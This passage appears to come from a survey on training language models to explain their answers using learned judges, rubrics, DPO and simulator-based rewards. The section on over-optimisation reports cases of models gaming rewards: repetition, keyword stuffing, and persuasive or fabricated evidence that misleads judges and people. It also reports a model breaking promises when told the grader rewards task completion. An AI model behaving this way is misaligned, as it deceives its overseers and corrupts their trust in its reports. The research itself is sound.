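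This is weak evidence about human preferences. Only the top explanation in each list came from a person. The other four came from fixed templates, including a sentence about penguin migration and umbrellas, and a formula assigned the scores. A regression model that could recognise these templates, as the ListNet model evidently could, would lower its error by spreading its scores out. The regression baseline may have trained badly. Bailleux and colleagues leave the comparison of their synthetic scores with people's scores to future work. They are right, though, that a judge needs to score good and bad rationales clearly differently, because the noise in policy-gradient training will hide a very small difference.

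### Using comparisons without a separate judge

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the model on people's comparisons without a reward model or PPO. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual objective, which is to maximise the reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. The best possible model for this objective has a known form. It multiplies the original model's probability of each text by exp(reward ÷ β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

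> reward = β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the original) + a term that depends only on the input

Nobody can calculate the last term in practice, because it involves a sum over every possible text. But Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two rewards for the same input, so the term cancels. Writing "log ratio" for the logarithm in the formula:

> gap = β × (log ratio of the preferred rationale − log ratio of the rejected one)
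>
> DPO loss = log(1 + e^−gap)

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with the model's own probabilities in place of a judge's scores. Backpropagation works because both rationales are fixed texts whose probabilities the model can calculate, so training doesn't require sampling words.

Suppose people prefer "Superb acting makes up for a slow plot" to "Cinemas show films" for the film review. Before training, the new and original models are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the new model becomes twice as likely to write the first rationale and half as likely to write the second, the log ratios are 0.69 and −0.69. With β at 0.1, the gap is about 0.14 and the loss falls only to 0.63. To reach a gap of 1, the model would have to multiply the odds of the first rationale over the second by about 22,000. With a larger β, a smaller change gives the same gap, so the model stays closer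 to the original.

In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than PPO-based methods. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the many variants that followed. DPO's main limitation for rationales is that the basic method learns only from pairs that people have already compared. If the model starts to write a new kind of rationale, a reward model can still score it, but DPO gets no feedback on it until someone collects more comparisons.

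The preferences don't have to come from people. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain a reward model's choices, and decides which explanation is better by experiment. A language model rewrites the responses to test whether the feature an explanation names changes the reward. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses DPO to make models' explanations more consistent with the words that influenced their answers. Three graduate students rated 80 explanations for plausibility, and the average was 2.92 out of 3 before this training and 2.88 after. This suggests DPO can optimize for another goal without making explanations noticeably less plausible, though scores so near the maximum left little room for improvement.

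### Entailment models as judges

Some judges need few or no human judgements of rationales. *ZARA* (Chen, Yen and colleagues, 2023) treats plausibility as whether one statement follows from another, which existing *entailment models* can be used to test. Such a model takes a premise and a hypothesis and gives the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

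Chen and colleagues wrote a conversion rule for each task. In one task, the model has to find the nonsensical sentence in a pair. For example, it picks "I drove my computer to the gas station" and explains that you can't drive a computer. The rule treats the rationale as the premise and the chosen sentence as the hypothesis, and the plausibility score is the probability that the rationale contradicts the sentence. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the rationale entails the model's answer. Both rules use the model's own answer, so in this respect ZARA is closer to the strict definition of plausibility than a filter that assumes the correct label.

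The score is then used to select training data. A model first learns from 48 examples with rationales. It then answers and explains unlabelled questions, and three entailment models score each answer with its rationale. The model trains again with the highest-scoring pairs added. The table shows its accuracy before and after this second round of training. The last two columns show how often a model's answer was right when people found its rationale plausible and when they did not.

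| Task | Accuracy, 0.2 billion parameters | Accuracy, 2.7 billion parameters | Right when plausible | Right when implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical sentences | 67.3 → 74.1% | 89.0 → 93.7% | 96.8% | 78.9% |
| Offensive posts | 67.5 → 72.9% | 71.7 → 76.1% | 91.8% | 56.4% |
| e-SNLI | 75.0 → 78.0% | 87.4 → 89.5% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| ECQA | 41.4 → 39.5% | 65.9 → 70.0% | 77.2% | 47.6% |

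This works because plausible rationales tend to accompany right answers (see the last two columns), so selecting for plausibility also selects for accuracy. But on ECQA nearly a quarter of the plausible rationales supported a wrong answer.

The evidence that the rationales improved is much weaker. Chen and colleagues scored them with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to human explanations. The scores rose on most tasks, but they were always close to a fixed fraction of accuracy. For the smallest model on nonsensical sentences, this fraction was about 0.91 both before and after the extra training. The explanation scores probably rose because more answers were right.

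Chen and colleagues also checked the judge against human ratings of 350 rationales per task. The median human rating generally rose with the judge's score, most clearly for nonsensical sentences and offensive posts. On e-SNLI, ratings varied widely even among the rationales the judge scored highest. Chen and colleagues suspect that the entailment models rely on superficial features. The conversion rule may also be at fault. It adds the rationale to the original premise, so if that premise already entails the hypothesis, the rationale can score highly whatever it adds. The multiple-choice rule has a different weakness, because a rationale that merely repeats the answer entails it perfectly.

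An entailment judge can also supervise an extractor. In *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) fine-tuned a judge on gold rationales for 10 per cent of their training data. They labelled sentences in the gold rationale as entailing a true claim or contradicting a false one, and all other sentences as neutral. They then used the judge to label sentences throughout the training set, and trained the extractor on those labels with ordinary cross-entropy.

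| Sentence F1 | FEVER | MultiRC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor trained on all gold rationales | 83.4 | 64.1 | 76.0 |
| Extractor trained on the judge's labels | 80.1 | 56.4 | 29.6 |
| Extractor without gold rationales | 38.9 | 23.1 | 10.3 |

The judge replaced most of the human work on FEVER and much of it on MultiRC. It failed on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, where a gold rationale can run to six consecutive sentences. The judge evaluates one sentence at a time, and many of these sentences look irrelevant on their own, so the extractor selected only a fifth as many sentences as the annotators did. Selecting so few would limit the F1 score to about 33 even if every choice were correct, which suggests that most of its choices were probably right. The extractor had learned to find the key sentence and leave out the context that people also marked.

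### Rewarding several qualities at once

Ramnath and colleagues developed MaRio, which combines several judges to train a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They first had GPT-3 write five rationales per training question and kept only those that led to the right answer. They trained the small model to imitate these rationales, then trained it further with Quark, which labels each text with a marker for its score group. MaRio uses a separate marker for each reward, so developers can later ask for text from the top group on every reward.

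| Reward | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | VERA's score for the rationale, from 0 to 1 |
| Consistency | Probability of the correct answer given the question and the rationale − its probability given the question alone |
| Diversity | Fraction of two-word sequences that are distinct × the same fraction for three words × the same for four |
| Correctness | 1 if the model's answer is right, otherwise 0 |

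VERA is an 11-billion-parameter language model trained to check commonsense statements. Its only input here is the rationale, so it measures whether the rationale is believable as a general statement, regardless of the question. The consistency reward does take the question into account, but only in relation to the correct answer.

Ramnath and colleagues compared MaRio with the same small model trained only by imitation. Three raters per item read the question, the correct answer and both rationales, then chose one rationale, both or neither. The last column shows the share of items on which a majority chose only MaRio's.

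| Dataset | Accuracy | VERA score | Consistency | Preferred only MaRio's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 57.6 → 65.1% | 0.33 → 0.39 | −0.02 → 0.04 | 83.2% |
| QuaRel | 77.0 → 79.9% | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.18 → 0.19 | 75.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 63.7 → 66.1% | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.05 → 0.09 | 71.5% |
| NumerSense | 46.2 → 55.3% | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 67.4% |
| QASC | 58.6 → 60.2% | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 66.6% |

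The human ratings of MaRio are some of the best evidence that training against learned judges can produce rationales people prefer. On OpenBookQA, raters clearly preferred MaRio's rationales even though accuracy rose by only 2.4 percentage points, so the improvement doesn't come from accuracy alone.

But the automatic scores hardly reflect what the raters liked. Ramnath and colleagues also compared MaRio on OpenBookQA with a model trained repeatedly on those of its own rationales that led to correct answers. The two models had the same VERA and diversity scores, and their accuracy and consistency were almost identical. Raters nevertheless preferred MaRio's rationales for 69.7 per cent of questions and the other model's for 22.9 per cent.

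The same project shows how a reward can fail. StrategyQA questions often depend on historical or scientific facts, so Ramnath and colleagues tried to reward factual accuracy. A specialised fact-checker was too slow because every score needed a call over the internet, so they asked another language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, whether each rationale was factually correct and used its probability of "yes" as the reward.

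The small model learned to repeat itself. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote twice that the snow leopard is a cat. Repeating a true statement is an easy way to remain factual. Ramnath and colleagues then added the diversity reward, which penalises repetition heavily. In the repeated sentence, 6 of the 11 two-word sequences are distinct, as are 6 of the 10 three-word sequences and 6 of the 9 four-word sequences. Multiplying these fractions gives a score of about 0.22, whereas the sentence written once scores 1.

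When trained with both rewards, the model started to leave its rationales unfinished. When asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it defined hypothermia and stopped without mentioning Venus. A definition is factual and doesn't repeat itself, so neither reward encouraged the model to continue. A reward for completeness would be the obvious fix, but Ramnath and colleagues know of no reliable automatic measure of completeness that works without gold rationales.

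### Rubrics

Newer systems often use a general language model as the judge and give it a *rubric*, a list of criteria to check one by one. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. This is much cheaper than asking experts to write them. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) turns the judge's verdicts into a single reward:

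> reward = sum of the points for all criteria ÷ total positive points available

A rubric for a rationale explaining the film review's positive label might give 3 points for naming something that supports the label, 2 for addressing the slow plot, and −2 for only repeating the label. Dividing the total by the maximum of 5 gives "Superb acting makes up for a slow plot" a score of 1, "The acting is superb" 0.6, and "The review is positive because it is favourable" −0.4. Each part of this reward has a stated meaning, unlike VERA's score. People also tend to answer narrow questions more consistently, which makes it easier to check the judge against them.

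Rubrics can reward the reasoning as well as the answer. *Genesis* (2026), which trains models to reason about images and text, uses a judge to check how much of a reference chain of reasoning the model covers and whether its steps are contradictory or circular. The correct final answer keeps the largest weight. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises plausibility measures that reward closeness to a single human explanation, because they ignore other valid explanations. Comparing a model's reasoning with one reference chain raises the same problem. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) tries to leave more room for alternatives by checking the facts and results first, and considering the quality of the reasoning process only if that check fails. It also warns that badly constrained rubrics encourage reward hacking.

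Individual criteria can still be useless for training. If every rationale passes a criterion, the model can't learn from it which rationale is better, and if the judge keeps changing its verdict, the criterion adds noise. *RAR^2* (2026) keeps criteria that are stable and that distinguish between responses to the same question. On benchmarks of professional questions, this improved results over ordinary rubric rewards by an average of 3.09 per cent for one model and 3.66 per cent for a larger one.

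More training doesn't always help. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model to follow complicated instructions, and its average rubric score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data, then declined. On separate prompts, the best version raised the score from 0.756 to 0.795 while making responses a third shorter, so the gain didn't come from longer responses. These gains are in answer quality, and we don't yet know whether readers would find rationales trained this way more convincing.

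### How well language-model judges agree with people

Results vary widely. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), three language models each judged 60 explanations of forecasts and matched the human verdict on 91.7 to 93.3 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.81 to 0.84. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, no judge's ratings correlated significantly with those of 48 people. Those people agreed well with each other on free-text explanations, with an alpha of 0.71, so noise in the human ratings is not an obvious explanation.

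The size of the differences between explanations may explain much of this contrast. Some models in the forecasting study explained themselves correctly 22 per cent of the time and others 89 per cent, so many of the verdicts were probably easy. The other study compared explanations from the same models before and after compression, and the differences were subtle. Its researchers suspect that the judges relied on surface features such as fluency and length. Training is closer to this harder case, because a reward has to distinguish between several rationales that the same model wrote for the same question.

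A judge that ranks whole systems correctly may still be a poor source of rewards. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares three methods of getting models to reason about human rights cases. Three model judges and three human annotators all ranked the methods in the same order. But on individual cases, the judges agreed with each other far more than the annotators did, and the judges' scores did not match the annotators' consensus. Averaging several such judges would make the reward more stable but would not bring it closer to human judgment.

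Judges generally do better on questions where people agree. *Play Favorites* (2025) finds this for ratings of models' answers, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for explanations of what parts of a neural network do. In the 2026 study, people agreed less about whether the plan for testing an explanation was sound, and kappa between judges and people on that question was only 0.48, so the researchers did not use this score as an official measure.

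Even when human ratings are reliable, developers still have to choose which people a judge should imitate. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two panels. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, and the experts predicted them no better than the judge did. A judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. The study used summaries, but readers of rationales also differ in their knowledge and expectations. A developer who wants to convince patients, for example, should test the judge against patients' ratings, because a judge that agrees with doctors may be poor at predicting what patients find convincing.

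## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard against a judge?

Researchers usually test a judge on ordinary rationales, but training favours the ones the judge scores highest. A rationale can score well because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and training rewards both. *Reward hacking* occurs when the score rises without any improvement in the quality it is meant to measure.

### Selecting for errors

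Suppose the judge's score is a rationale's true quality plus a random error:

> proxy score = true quality + error

Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then correlates at 0.71 with true quality, which would be respectable for a judge.

Now sample 100 rationales and keep the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The score has a variance of 2 and so a standard deviation of 1.41, which means the winner scores about 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of this is quality. With means of zero, it is:

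> expected true quality = proxy score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

The variances are equal, so the winner's true quality is about 1.8 and the rest of its score is error. The errors average zero across all the rationales, which is why an ordinary test of the judge wouldn't reveal the problem.

| Rationales sampled | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the truly best one |
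|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

With this kind of error, harder selection delivers less than the score promises, but it still finds better rationales.

That changes if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1 ÷ x², for any x above 1. Among 10,000 rationales, the largest error is typically about 100 and the second largest about 70, while true quality hardly ever exceeds 4. The rationale with the largest error almost always wins, so the winner's true quality averages close to 0, no better than that of a rationale picked at random.

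*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty doesn't solve this when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model, because it can make rare rationales with huge errors much more likely with little increase in KL divergence. In the example above, about one rationale in a million has an error over 1,000. Raising the probability of such rationales to 1 per cent adds at least 10 to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08. Kwa and colleagues also measured real reward models and found their errors consistent with light tails, so the result is more a warning about future rewards than an explanation of past failures.

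A more ordinary cause is that the judge's errors depend on things the model can change. Gao and colleagues give the example of a judge whose training data contains only cases where longer answers are better. The judge may learn that longer is always better, and the model will then write answers far longer than any in that data. The same could easily happen with rationales. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a model's prompt to raise the score a judge gave the model's rationales. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the system made the model begin every rationale with boilerplate full of them. The judge had matched human labels on 80 per cent of the 15 examples the developers used to tune it, but on only 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54. MaRio's factuality reward, which taught a model to repeat itself, failed in much the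 same way.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preference labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

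The gold score usually rose at first and then fell, which they call *over-optimisation*. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the new model and the original. They found:

> keeping the best of n samples: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
>
> reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes the early benefit, and β describes how quickly it wears off. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the first curve peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. Keeping the best of about 150 samples reaches the peak, while getting back to zero would take about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

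Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in true quality to outputs that differ from the reward model's training data. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because true quality would keep rising if the errors were of that kind. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Because the experiment treats the gold model as right by definition, the curves leave out any harm from mistakes in human ratings.

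Later work has mostly confirmed and extended this pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. A simpler quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape.

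Gao and colleagues couldn't find a neat rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and support it with a proof and experiments that used up to 300,000 comparisons:

> achievable gain ∝ square root of the smaller of (KL divergence, log of the number of comparisons)

If data is the limit, going from 5,000 to 50,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 13 per cent. The rule also suggests that the KL divergence allowed during training should grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

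The early rise in quality is not guaranteed. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school maths problems. A judge read each worked solution without seeing the correct answer, and its estimate of the probability that the solution was right determined the reward. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, tested on 200 new problems before and after 150 training steps. AUROC measures how well each judge separated right solutions from wrong ones at the start.

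| Source of the reward | AUROC | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.68 | 78 → 99% | 61 → 43% |
| Llama judge, 3 billion | 0.70 | 65 → 93% | 61 → 44% |
| Qwen judge, 3 billion | 0.81 | 69 → 90% | 61 → 59% |
| Qwen judge, 7 billion | 0.87 | 66 → 78% | 61 → 61% |
| The correct answers | – | – | 61 → 65% |

Better judges limited the damage, but none clearly improved accuracy. The last row shows that this model could improve. On a larger test of 500 problems, training on the correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. A model a third of the size didn't clearly improve with either kind of reward, so its lack of improvement may not be due to the judge.

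The best judge accepted a plausible-looking solution that correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then adds these up to 31 instead of 41.

### Judges that accept too readily

Wang's experiment changes the answer and the explanation together. To isolate the explanation's effect, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the answers fixed in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. The main part of their benchmark, JUPE, contains 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models see things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered all of them and got 96 wrong. Fourteen judges that can read images and text then rated each answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". They had the image and the question but not the correct answer.

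The judges rated every answer without an explanation and again with several kinds:

- a *plain* justification, written after the answer
- the *chain of thought* that GPT-5.4 mini wrote along with the answer
- a *persuasive* rewrite, using one of 41 techniques such as flattery or expert endorsement
- *vacuous* text, which sounds like an explanation but mentions nothing specific
- a *mismatched* explanation, taken from another question in the same field

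The last two are controls. Vacuous text tests whether judges respond to the mere presence of an explanation, and mismatched text tests whether fluent reasoning sways them even when it doesn't support the answer. The table gives averages over the 14 judges.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
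| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% |

A plain justification misled judges as much as deliberate persuasion did. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of rhetoric in the explanations was also unrelated to how far they misled judges. Even when judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted it 36 to 39 per cent of the time when it came with a plausible one, compared with 10 per cent for vacuous text. The controls suggest that support for the particular answer is what sways judges.

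Overall accuracy hides most of this. It fell from 58.3 per cent to between 56.4 and 56.7, because the judges also accepted more of the right answers. Cai and colleagues use *signal detection theory* to separate the two effects. The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is right, and that the judge accepts the answer if the evidence exceeds a cut-off. A judge can therefore change in two ways. *Discriminability* (d′) is the distance between the average evidence for right and wrong answers, and the *criterion* (c) is the position of the cut-off:

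> d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)
>
> c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative numbers. A lower c means a judge that accepts more readily. Applying the formulas to the averages in the table gives:

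| | z, wrong answers | z, right answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.19 | −0.73 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain explanation | −0.53 | −1.15 | 0.61 | −0.84 |

The judges' cut-off (c) moves a long way, but their ability to tell right from wrong (d′) hardly changes. Cai and colleagues found the same thing when they calculated both measures for each judge separately. A plain explanation lowered c by 0.39 on average, while d′ rose by 0.04, well within its margin of error.

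Rationales differ in how much they raise the judge's score, and training favours the ones that raise it most, whether or not the answer is right. If they all raised it equally, the increases would cancel out in training that compares several outputs for the same question, and would do little harm.

Two judges rejected more wrong answers when given a plain explanation than when given none. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5 to 67.7 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 28.1 to 38.5 per cent. Gemini's cut-off for accepting answers became slightly stricter, by about the same amount with vacuous text as with plausible explanations, so the content seems to have made little difference. Luna's rate rose because it became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and vacuous text also helped it. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, however, Luna's rejection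 of wrong answers fell from 75.0 to 70.8 per cent with plain explanations.

Persuasive explanations can mislead judges even on questions they can usually answer correctly. On JUPE's other 70 questions, which are easier, the judges were right 93 per cent of the time when answering on their own. They rejected 84 per cent of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only about 77 per cent of those with a persuasive one. The study ran the commercial judges at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better with more reasoning. However, explanations swayed six open models almost as much when the models reasoned before giving a verdict as when they did not.

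### Whether people fail in the same way

People seem to be vulnerable too, at least when they are short of time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward model that has learned from people's judgements. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests.

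Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table compares people's judgements of the models before and after training.

| Task | Reward | People's error rate | Wrong outputs people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Trained on ratings of arguments | 42.9 → 58.5% | 41.0 → 65.1% |
| Reading | Trained on users' preferences between chatbots | 40.8 → 48.2% | 46.7 → 70.2% |
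| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 31.3 → 45.7% | 29.6 → 47.9% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The models already invented evidence before training, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence was convincing. One argument for a wrong answer included made-up statistics, which a reader cited as a reason for agreeing with it. The trained models also contradicted themselves less often.

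These results are fairly solid for such a small study. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of the evaluators, depending on the task, so a few gullible people can't explain the increase. The evaluators also spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the original models'. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on whether their outputs were correct, the models improved and their mistakes misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

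The failure was also worse than in JUPE, where overall accuracy barely moved. A likely reason is that JUPE's explanations came from a model that had not been trained against the judges. However, the programming reward only imitated how people check programs, and experts with unlimited time might have done much better. No one seems to have directly replicated the result with human evaluators yet.

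*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that as models learned to persuade, they more often judged fabricated claims to be true evidence, especially when their prompt put them back in the persuader's role. A developer therefore can't count on a model to catch its own fabrications later. But a given version of the model could more easily identify fabrications from later in training, which doesn't fit neatly with Wen and colleagues' study, where fabrications became more convincing.

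Training can also make a model act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies on invented documents about what the grader rewards, then gave the copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The study didn't test rationales, but a model like this might well write whatever reasons it expects its judge to reward.

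### What the remedies achieve

*KL penalties* keep the model close to the original, where the judge is more reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, though, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, with or without a penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Using one is still sensible, because developers usually have no gold score they can use to decide when to stop.

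*Ensembles* average several judges so that their individual errors partly cancel. In the example with 100 rationales, averaging four judges with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.25 and raises the winner's true quality from about 1.8 to 2.2. If half of each judge's error variance instead comes from a mistake they all share, four judges raise it to only about 2.0, and adding more can't raise it past 2.05. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, in general, training converges on the judges' average preference as an ensemble grows, including any bias they share.

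In practice, judges in an ensemble often share mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used simulated preferences to make an early case for ensembles. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used real human preferences and found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles didn't prevent. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of judges gave a smoother reward than a single judge, but late in training the reward still rose while accuracy on maths problems fell.

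*Refreshed human labels* address the problem more directly. After a round of training, people compare the model's new outputs, and developers add those comparisons to the data used to retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. The new labels reduce the harm from unfamiliar outputs but not from random noise in the ratings. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried four rounds with a gold reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank, and keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than the alternatives. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Real people might do worse than a gold model, since fresh labels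 don't help if the new rationales mislead the labellers.

*Asking the judge to solve the task first* sounds promising, because a judge with its own answer has something to compare. Cai and colleagues tested this and other one-sentence instructions on ten judges, using persuasive explanations:

| Instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% |
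| Explanation shown, no extra instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Telling judges to solve the problem first recovered only about a fifth of the lost rejections. This wasn't a very thorough test, because the prompt also limited the judges' output to a verdict letter, which left no room for written working. Telling them to be conservative worked better on average, but the results varied widely. It nearly doubled Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers, from 25.8 to 48.5 per cent, and slightly reduced InternVL3.5-8B's. Discriminability, calculated from the averages, is between 0.51 and 0.55 in each of the first four rows. The instructions therefore mostly moved the cut-off back towards rejection,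 without making the judges much better at recognising wrong answers.

*Judging the answer without the explanation* removes the source of the influence. In the table, the judges once again reject 40.2 per cent of wrong answers, but they also reject twice as many right answers. A developer who can check answers against a key should do that instead, as experiments by Wang and by Wen and colleagues suggest.

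Neither method measures the quality of the rationale. The developer needs a second reward for that, which could come from a judge that reads the rationale or from measuring whether it helps a reader. Keeping the two rewards separate would at least stop a persuasive rationale from earning credit for a wrong answer, although JUPE didn't test this arrangement in training.

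## Can training reward what a rationale does for its reader?

Developers can measure how a rationale affects its reader instead of asking a judge for an opinion of it. They give a reader a task and check whether the reader does better with the rationale than without it. A rationale that only sounds good should get no credit on this test.

What the test measures depends on the reader's task. It measures *simulatability* if the reader has to predict the task model's answer, and how far the rationale helps with the problem itself if the reader has to find the correct answer. These measures diverge when the model is wrong. Suppose it wrongly calls the film review negative and explains, "A slow plot makes a film tedious." This helps the reader predict the model's answer but draws the reader away from the correct label. Simulatability matters more to someone supervising the model, and help with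 the problem matters more to someone using it for advice.

### Predicting the model's answer

People took a test of this kind in the UNIREX user study, but training requires far more rationales to be read than people can manage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues therefore use a *simulator* in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), a small language model that learns to predict the task model's answers. They sometimes hide the input or the rationale while training the simulator so that it learns to use both.

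The simulator's accuracy alone says little about the rationale. The simulator might have guessed the answer from the input, or the rationale might simply state it, which is *label leakage*. Hase and colleagues count a rationale as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the rationale alone. They then calculate the *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS) score:

> gain = simulator's accuracy with input and rationale − its accuracy with the input alone
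>
> LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking rationales + average gain for non-leaking rationales)

An invented example with 1,000 rationales shows why they average the two groups separately:

| Rationales | Number | Accuracy, input alone | Accuracy, input and rationale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 80% | 98% | +18 |
| Not leaking | 100 | 70% | 55% | −15 |

The average gain over all 1,000 rationales is 14.7 points, but the LAS score is only 1.5, because the rationales that don't give the answer away lower the simulator's accuracy. Without separate averages for leaking and non-leaking rationales, the leaking ones would dominate the result. Even human explanations leak about 85 per cent of the time in CoS-E and 97 per cent in e-SNLI. Hase and colleagues got a result similar to this invented case with one of the models they tested on SNLI. The simulator predicted 93.7 per cent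 of the model's answers when given its explanations, but the LAS score was −15.8.

The score has its own weaknesses. In e-SNLI, half of it depends on the 3 per cent of human explanations that don't leak. The non-leaking group also mixes explanations that give no hint with ones that hint at the wrong answer. For example, one CommonsenseQA item asks when people buy more products. The correct answer is "economic boom", but the human explanation just repeats a wrong option, "being able to use". That explanation counts as non-leaking, and it misled the simulator.

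### Training a model and its reader together

Hase and colleagues also turned the test into a training game for two models. The simulator learns to predict the task model's answers. The task model learns the task, imitates human explanations, and earns a reward when its explanations help the simulator:

> reward = α × probability of the model's answer given input and rationale − (1 − α) × probability of the model's answer given the rationale alone

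The second term penalises leaks. Only the explanations are trained on this reward, so the task model gains nothing by switching to answers that are easier to predict. With α at 0.5 and invented probabilities, three rationales for calling the film review positive would earn:

| Rationale | With the review | Alone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review is positive. | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
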